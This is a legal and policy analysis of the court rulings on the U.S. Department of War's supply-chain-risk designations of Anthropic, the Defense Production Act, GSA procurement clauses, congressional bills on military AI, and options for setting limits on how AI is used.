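| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defense authorization act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
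| Who may use it | The Secretary of War and the heads of the armed services' departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
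| What the agency must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, but an agency may postpone it when the need is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1 |

Both definitions cover a supplier that hides code in a radar to switch it off in wartime, since it would be an adversary committing sabotage and also a person manipulating the product. The difference between the definitions matters for a supplier that openly sells a chatbot trained to decline some requests. That supplier is hard to describe as an adversary, and whether it "manipulates" the chatbot depends on whether the word implies bad intent.

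### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on August 27 on three measures: Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's post barring military contractors from any business with the company, and the designation under section 3252. She found for Anthropic on free speech, due process and statutory grounds. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), each ground would have been enough by itself.

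To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that a contract dispute involved no speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had been arguing publicly about how the government should use AI, and that the Supreme Court has recognized that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern.

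The government did not contest the discouraging effect. Over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about working with it. The company expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Department-related clients if the measures stayed in force.

Lin inferred the motive largely from the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and in his memorandum, Michael had counted the company's public statements against it. Hegseth had also announced the designation before anyone at the Department had assessed the risk. Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make a public example of a critic.

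The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years while the Department praised Claude, and nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Government lawyers pointed out that the Department had kept negotiating after Amodei's public statement, which seems inconsistent with punishing Anthropic for speaking. But Lin reasoned that if officials were still willing to sign a contract, Anthropic's public criticism had angered them more than its position on the terms.

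The timeline gives the government a better argument than Lin allowed. Hegseth had delivered his ultimatum two days before Amodei's statement, and Anthropic could escape the designation by accepting "all lawful uses," which makes the threat look like pressure over contract terms. Lin could reply that Amodei had already aired the disagreement in the New York Times on February 12, and that Trump announced the punishment more than an hour before the deadline for accepting the terms.

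Government lawyers also asked for the more lenient test that applies when the government acts as an employer or a buyer. Under that test, courts weigh a person's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that it did not apply, because the measures went far beyond the government's own purchases. Under Hegseth's post, a company that made boots for the Army and used Claude for its payroll would have had to give up either Claude or its Army business. The government conceded that no statute authorized such an order, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too.

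On due process, Lin held that, except in a real emergency, the government must give a company notice and a chance to answer before branding it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for government work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, about the government's labeling of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company. Michael's memorandum rested mainly on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected this if it had been given notice.

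She also found that the definition in section 3252 covers "covert acts or hacks," not an openly stated position on contract terms. The Department had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any less intrusive measure, although the statute requires that discussion. The Department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was also negotiating the contract. A vendor's background report on Anthropic, dated the day before Hegseth's post, contained no evidence of the risks he later cited.

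Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. But she set the designation aside, made her March injunction permanent and refused to suspend her ruling for even a week.

Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, agreed with Lin that national security must not become "a phrase that ends judicial review." But he objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves some control over lawful uses.

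### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a different designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair. But they described the danger to the company as "relatively contained," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtained AI "during an active military conflict."

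In their briefs, the two sides disagreed about how closely the judges should review the designation. Government lawyers argued that courts owe the most deference to predictions about national security. Anthropic called the designation "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification," according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

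A D.C. Circuit panel split on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees.

Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control." Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates how Claude works. RedState reports that Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a risk. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. The majority answered that the word does not always imply bad intent and that Congress had written "any person," not "an adversary." Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions," but held that whether the statute applies depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

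After deciding that the statute covered Anthropic, the majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's judgment that Claude was a risk. It also rejected the constitutional claims. On free speech, it held that the designation stemmed from the company's refusal to accept contract terms and "Not Its Speech," in the words of the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority treated the Department's procedural failures as harmless because giving Anthropic notice and a hearing first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

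Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the argument in May, she told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and asked, "Is there some evidence that I haven't found that you're a bad actor?" She called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

The text gives the majority's reading some support. When Congress wrote the newer law in 2018, it had the older statute to copy from but replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate," presumably to make the law reach further. A supplier might also "extract data" without malice, for instance by collecting usage statistics to improve its product.

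But the reading is very broad, because every AI developer trains its models to decline some requests and every software company controls how its product works. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. The majority's defenders can answer that an agency must still find exclusion necessary and reject milder measures before it acts. That is a weak safeguard if judges defer to the agency on both findings, as this panel did.

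The majority's reasoning also fits trained refusals better than it fits the red lines. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude," whereas the two red lines at the Department were contract clauses that the company could not enforce technically. If Anthropic had dropped both clauses, it would still have been manipulating Claude in the majority's sense. OpenAI would also be manipulating its model in that sense, because the model runs behind the company's own filters.

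### Where the rulings agree and conflict

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The two rulings are consistent as far as the statutes go, because a company that is not an adversary under section 3252 can still be a person who manipulates a product under section 4713. Together, the rulings leave the Department with less power than Hegseth claimed in February, but enough to remove Claude.

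| Measure | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to every agency | Lin held it unlawful | Agencies may not carry it out, though each may stop buying Claude for reasons of its own |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Lin held it unlawful | Contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the Department |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin set it aside | None |
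| Designation under section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | The Department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Department work |

Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiation, but the courts disagreed about his reasons. Lin found that he had acted because of what Anthropic said, while the D.C. Circuit found that he had acted because of what Anthropic refused to sign. The statutes do not explain this disagreement, though different rules may account for some of it. On the constitutional claims, Lin allowed evidence from outside the Department's file, including Michael's friendly email of March 4. The D.C. Circuit stressed deference to the Secretary. But a judge can defer to officials about a security risk without deferring to them about their own motives.

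Hegseth was punishing the refusal if he would have blacklisted a company that refused the Department's terms and said nothing in public, but not one that signed the terms and attacked them in the press. If he would have blacklisted only the second company, he was punishing speech.

OpenAI was something like the second company, and its experience supports the D.C. Circuit's view. The Department signed a contract with OpenAI even though Altman had publicly said he shared the red lines. But Altman was not publicly fighting the Department, so this shows only that officials would tolerate mild agreement with Anthropic. The best evidence for Lin's view is the government's later statement that its fear of a secretly altered model did not depend on the contract. If that is true, the refusal to sign cannot be the whole explanation.

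The courts also differ over notice. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, a panel of the same court concluded that such a chance would have made no difference for Anthropic. The two outcomes are easier to reconcile if the majority read the statute correctly. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's error about remote access, but it could not have denied that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. If that fact alone was enough under the statute, Anthropic had little to correct.

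### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing, either by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition raised four issues:

- The majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor."
- Hegseth had bypassed the statute's requirements on notice and response.
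- The ruling conflicted with the circuit's own decisions on due process.
- The majority had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, supported the request in October. On November 18, according to Foretek, the government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions for the circuit to settle. That objection matters because full appeals courts rarely rehear a panel's decision, and normally do so only when it conflicts with earlier ones or raises a question of exceptional importance.

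In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are only modest evidence without a count of the similar requests the court turned down. The court had not acted on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20.

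In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A permanent injunction has since replaced the March one, so the government would have to get Lin's August judgment overturned to lift it. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about the motive and the full D.C. Circuit stood by its panel's ruling, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

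### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. He chose to exclude the company instead, although he declared in a February 27 post that it would keep serving the Department for up to six months. Trump wrote that if the company was not helpful during the changeover, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply." Anthropic had already offered to help, so neither man had to identify the legal power he would use.

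Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the President require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before other customers' orders. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an executive can go to prison for up to a year. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the company from lawsuits by customers who had to wait. The Act once let Presidents seize property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the other powers expire unless Congress renews them periodically.

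Most uses of the Act are routine. The Department puts a priority rating on roughly 300,000 orders a year, usually for things the supplier is happy to sell. Presidents have also used it in emergencies. In January 2001, Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush ordered gas companies to keep supplying a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. In 2020 Trump used the Act to hurry General Motors into making ventilators, and in 2022 Joe Biden used it to speed up the production of baby formula.

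In an October 2023 order, Biden also used the Act's information-gathering provisions to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of these presidents used the Act to make a company change how its product behaved after the company had refused on principle.

### Ordering Claude without the red lines

The Department's best case would have been an order for the existing version of Claude Gov without the two clauses, because Anthropic would not have had to change the software. The Act lets the President require "acceptance and performance" of an order, and a supplier could easily defeat that power by attaching any condition it liked. For example, a steel mill in 1951 could hardly have accepted an Army order on condition that none of its steel went into bombs.

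Anthropic could answer that the Act governs which orders a supplier fills first but not the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order when the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment," as long as the supplier treats its customers alike. Anthropic could claim that its usage policy, which has always come with its models, is one of those terms.

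Government lawyers would probably reply that "terms of sale" means matters such as price and delivery. They could add that Anthropic had already dropped many restrictions for the government, so its terms were negotiable rather than regularly established. The Commerce Department could also rewrite its rule, but the new rule could not give the President more power than Congress did. No court has decided whether a usage policy counts as a term of sale.

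### Ordering a retrained model

The Department might also want a model that reliably does what the red lines forbid. Even without the clauses, Claude Gov might decline some of those tasks or do them badly, and the Department would then have to order Anthropic to train a different model.

The argument for that power is that the military often buys goods made to its own specifications, and the Act covers services as well as materials. Anthropic can do the work, since it already trains separate models for national security customers. The government has also used the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which the company did not normally produce.

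The argument against using the Act this way is that the rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. No customer can buy a version of Claude built to choose targets without human approval, so Anthropic would have to create a new product, not just fill the Department's order ahead of others. Courts have also grown wary of reading sweeping new powers into old statutes. General Motors' production of ventilators does not show that the Act can force an unwilling company to create something new, because General Motors was willing to make them.

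Compulsion would also be hard to carry out. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so engineers who objected could resign. If the new model still refused some requests, the Department might not be able to tell whether Anthropic had disobeyed or had tried to comply and failed.

Lin, like Amodei, thought that Hegseth's threat to use the Act did not fit with calling Anthropic a danger. The two are not strictly contradictory, because a country that depends on a supplier it distrusts, the way much of Europe depended on Russian gas, has good reason to take control of the supply or replace it. But ordering a distrusted company to train the next model would give it an opportunity to make the hidden changes that the Department said it feared.

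### The free-speech objection

An order under the Act could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Applied to AI, the objection has three premises:

1. A developer expresses its own judgments when it decides how its model will answer.
2. An order to retrain the model would make the developer express judgments it rejects.
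3. The government can get what it needs in some other way, such as buying from a competitor.

The first premise is the most disputed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it uses its own standards to choose which posts to show. Anthropic similarly decides which requests Claude should decline and how Claude should explain its refusals. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the choice to an AI system. Courts have also treated computer code as partly speech and partly a working tool, and have let the government regulate what the tool does. A model that ranks targets looks more like a tool than a model that discusses ethics does.

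Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring it to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that the government was forcing it to write code that contradicted its values. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no court ruled on that argument.

The objection is much weaker against an order that only removes the two clauses. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to giving military recruiters the same access to students as other employers, because the military then excluded openly gay people. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Congress could require equal access, because the schools remained free to criticize the policy. The government could argue that Anthropic would also be free to criticize the uses of a model it had to deliver.

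Anthropic could answer that helping recruiters send emails and book rooms is a much smaller contribution than supplying the system that does the disputed work. This argument is more about complicity than speech, and American law protects companies' consciences less consistently than their speech. A developer that obeyed an order would at least bear less blame for the result than one that sold willingly.

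In her retaliation ruling, Lin protected what Amodei had said about Claude's limits but did not decide whether training a model to refuse is itself a form of speech. Another judge could therefore agree with her entirely and still uphold an order to deliver Claude without the red lines.

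## Limits set by legislatures and procurement rules

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit decided how the government may treat a supplier that sets limits, but neither had to decide what the limits should be. Some people on both sides think that neither a company nor the executive branch should settle that question alone. Amodei called for legislation while defending Anthropic's red lines. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said at an Armed Services Committee hearing that there was "really no law" on the military's use of AI and added, "That's on us, on a bipartisan basis," according to a story on Newswav. In June, Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted limits that Democrats had drafted.

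### The General Services Administration's clause

The executive branch tried to remove developers' limits through its purchasing rules. On March 6, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a clause for its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements from which agencies order goods and services. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would have contractors give the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose." The clause would also override conflicting commercial terms, which is where developers put their usage policies.

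The contractor would often be a different company from the developer. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm gets its model through an online agreement that it cannot negotiate, yet it would have to certify that the developer complied with the whole clause. If the agency then used the tool for something the developer forbids, the firm would have to break its promise to one of them.

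Companies asked for more time to respond, and GSA moved the comment deadline from March 20 to April 3 and left the clause out of its next contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) suggested sorting AI into three tiers and applying the clause only when AI directly produces what the contract is for or makes decisions. The clause would not apply to AI embedded in ordinary commercial software or to tools that only help staff do the work.

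In June GSA published a much narrower version. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it limits the government's license to the purposes and scope of work stated in each contract or order, and to features that the developer sells commercially. The clause applies only when a large language model processes government data. It was still a proposal when written comments closed on August 3.

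Under the June version, an agency that wanted to match purchased location records to names would have to include that work in an order, and the supplier could decline it. The limit to commercial features also suggests agencies would take a model with its trained refusals in place. But an agency could describe the purpose as "data analysis" and regain much of the freedom the March draft offered.

GSA kept one demand about how models behave, which is that they follow "unbiased AI principles." These include being truthful and not manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas." The government must give a contractor written notice of a violation and a chance to fix it before charging the contractor for the cost of replacing the model, which is much more protection than Hegseth gave Anthropic.

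GSA's June revision does not help a developer that sells directly to the Department of War, which writes its own contracts. In NSPM-11, Trump told security agencies to avoid suppliers that could prevent the use of their systems. A developer could therefore sell the same model to one part of the government for stated purposes and to another for all lawful uses.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several laws on military AI in 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes most of the Senate proposals, and UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* gives more detail on one of them. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a later proposal.

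| Sponsors | Introduced | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | March | Limits the Pentagon's use of AI and bars it from deciding on a nuclear strike |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | June 2 | Bans AI from targeting nuclear weapons |
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | June 8 | Restricts AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and bars AI from deciding on a nuclear launch |
| Adam Schiff | June 8 | Adds oversight of AI weapons and AI surveillance |
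| Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam | By June | Keeps commanders responsible for the use of force |
| A bipartisan group | July | Requires human oversight of lethal AI, and a check of AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for five years |

The Coons-Reed bill has advanced furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee included most of it in its draft of the annual defense authorization act, along with much of Kelly's bill, including his requirement that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Coons was the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, and Reed was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee.

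In the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), Coons and Reed wrote that the Department should "maximize uses" of AI, with some exceptions. One would prohibit using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used," which seems to cover records bought from data brokers. But the same clause exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law." The Department's lawyers already argue that buying such records is lawful, so they could say the exemption allows the Department to use them for monitoring without a warrant.

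The clause also covers different people than Anthropic's original red line did. It applies to anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States, including foreign students, but not to Americans living abroad.

The bill would forbid lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase taken from Directive 3000.09. The directive doesn't define these levels, and the bill defines them only by how dangerous a failure would be. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose more. The definitions don't specify whether a person must choose each target or may supervise a hundred drones at once.

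The committee's draft is more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that people be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the Department keep records of the data and logic the system used to select targets. Such records would help investigators after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, where the public still cannot tell what part AI played.

The Coons-Reed bill would also settle the question about guns like Phalanx, because it exempts supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks. It is less clear how the bill would treat software that ranks targets, because its review requirements cover any "artificial intelligence capability," but its exemptions include systems "that are not weapon systems."

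The July bill deals directly with that software by requiring the check against a non-AI source. The check would catch some of the information a model made up, but not errors in older records. An officer who compared the Minab school with the outdated target database could have met the requirement and still approved the strike.

The Coons-Reed bill does not limit the Department's power to exclude a supplier, although Coons presented the bill partly as a response to the treatment of Anthropic. In his office's *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), he criticized the Department for threatening companies "when they balk at demands to perform illegal acts." Amodei also objected to surveillance that is legal. Under the bill, a developer that wanted a stricter limit than Congress had set could still be treated as Anthropic was.

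### The defense bill in late 2026

The House passed its version of the defense authorization act on July 22. Its AI provisions include a program for reporting AI failures and a framework for putting new models into service faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to begin debate on its version. Democrats voted against starting debate even though the bill contained their party's limits on AI. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

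Committee staff from the two chambers have since been negotiating a compromise. They were still negotiating on November 28, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). No limit on military AI from any of the year's bills had become law by then. The bills lapse if Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could bring the limits back next year. If Trump vetoed them, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives with everyone voting. By November 12 Democrats and their allies had won at least 55 seats in the Senate and 255 in the House, so they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

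### Europe's bans and their exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. The banned uses include scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The bans apply to both developers and customers, so a customer can't avoid them by switching to a more permissive supplier.

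The Act generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, but national law may allow it for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police may start immediately but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data.

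But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates it. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. A European intelligence agency's use of AI to profile people would therefore fall outside the Act, though national law and human rights law would still apply. So the Act has no equivalent of either of Anthropic's red lines for armies or intelligence services. If the police used the same software, the Act would apply.

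The EU's AI Act leaves developers' own limits in place. It generally requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document their usage policies for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. A developer may thus forbid more than the law does, although the Act does not oblige a government to accept those terms.

### Who decides, how fast, and who can appeal

Congress could copy the European bans without copying the exemption, but a statute is only one way to take the decision away from a single company or department. An independent body could certify that a model is fit for a use. A developer could set limits that expire unless it renews them based on evidence. The government could also buy from several suppliers with different terms. All of these arrangements have to work for commanders who need to act quickly and for citizens who may never learn that an agency has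 studied them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in a statute | Congress, usually with the President's agreement | Months or years | People who can prove to a court that the breach injured them |
| Independent certification | Testers outside the developer and the military program | Depends on the tests and staff, for every new version | The developer or the Department, if the rules allow it |
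| Developer limits that expire | The developer at first, then whoever judges the evidence | By a date known in advance | The customer, at renewal |
| Several suppliers with different terms | Each supplier, then the customer | At once if another supplier is ready | Nobody outside the contract |

Limits set by statute meet the Department's main objection, because voters can remove the legislators who wrote them. They also give officers one set of rules for every model. Developers would benefit too, since a rival could not win a contract by agreeing to uses that Congress had banned.

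The Department's best reply is that military AI policy may need to change faster than Congress can act. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael told senators in May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating," partly because of lessons from Iran, and that he expected such policies to change more often than before. In 2023, members of both parties in Congress proposed banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, and negotiators are still working on a ban. The European 24-hour rule could ease this problem for surveillance, but a commander facing a new weapon may need a standing exception.

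Even with a statute, developers would still worry about secret interpretations of the law. Coons and Reed's bill would require privacy assessments and annual reports to Congress, but it gives nobody a new right to sue. Developers could also still object to being complicit, because Congress can authorize a use that they think is wrong.

**Independent certification.** A certifier could address the Department's suspicion that a developer exaggerates its model's faults, and the developer's suspicion that the Department ignores them. How well this works would depend on the certifier's independence. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify each system before formal development and again before use. Michael, who tried to remove Anthropic's limits, holds that post, so he would judge whether the Department's AI was safe.

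Coons and Reed would also require the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to check every covered system in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Department's 2027 budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, after Hegseth had already halved its staff. Paying the developer to do the checking would create a conflict of interest. US aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it.

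Certification also has to keep up with new versions of the model. A verification under the Coons-Reed bill would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant." If a developer released a new version every six months, an approval granted in January 2027 might cover five later versions before it expired. The bill also calls for testing changes to a system, which would help if the testers had enough staff. But Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, and a thorough review could take longer.

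Certification could not settle the dispute over surveillance, because a model that profiled protesters with perfect accuracy would pass a reliability test. It suits only limits based on reliability, and even for those the Department could object to waiting for a certificate during a war.

**Developer limits that expire.** Suppose Anthropic's contract forbade autonomous targeting until June 2028, after which the ban would lapse unless the company showed an agreed reviewer that its latest model still made too many mistakes. The Department could plan around the date. Anthropic would need results from conditions like the Department's to show this, so the contract would have to give the reviewer that data.

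Legislators have proposed similar limits. A memo about the Coons-Reed bill described human oversight and a manual override as necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold," according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). The July bill would end its target check after five years whether or not AI had improved. A limit that depends on a reliability threshold may never end if nobody agrees how to measure reliability, but one with a fixed end date may end too early.

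The Coons-Reed bill would let the Department use a weapon that nobody monitors continuously if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable for the task than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption within 30 days. That committee veto might not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a law, and a single committee has less claim to such a power than a whole house.

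A contract clause that expires would answer the complaint that a developer can prolong a technical limit forever. It would not resolve the Department's complaint that a company set the limit, though a shorter term would weaken that complaint. An expiring clause would not suit a limit based on conscience.

The Department could buy models from several suppliers with different terms, which would require no new law or certifier. It could use Claude for the work Anthropic allows and another company's model for the rest, so officials would keep the final decision and each developer could avoid contributing to what it opposes. If the second supplier were already on the classified networks, an officer would not have to wait for a contract or an exception. The Department would have to track which model did which task and stop insisting that every supplier accept all lawful uses.

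This arrangement does the least for the people a limit is supposed to protect, because in practice the most permissive capable supplier would set the limit. It also would not help the Department if every supplier refused the same lawful use.
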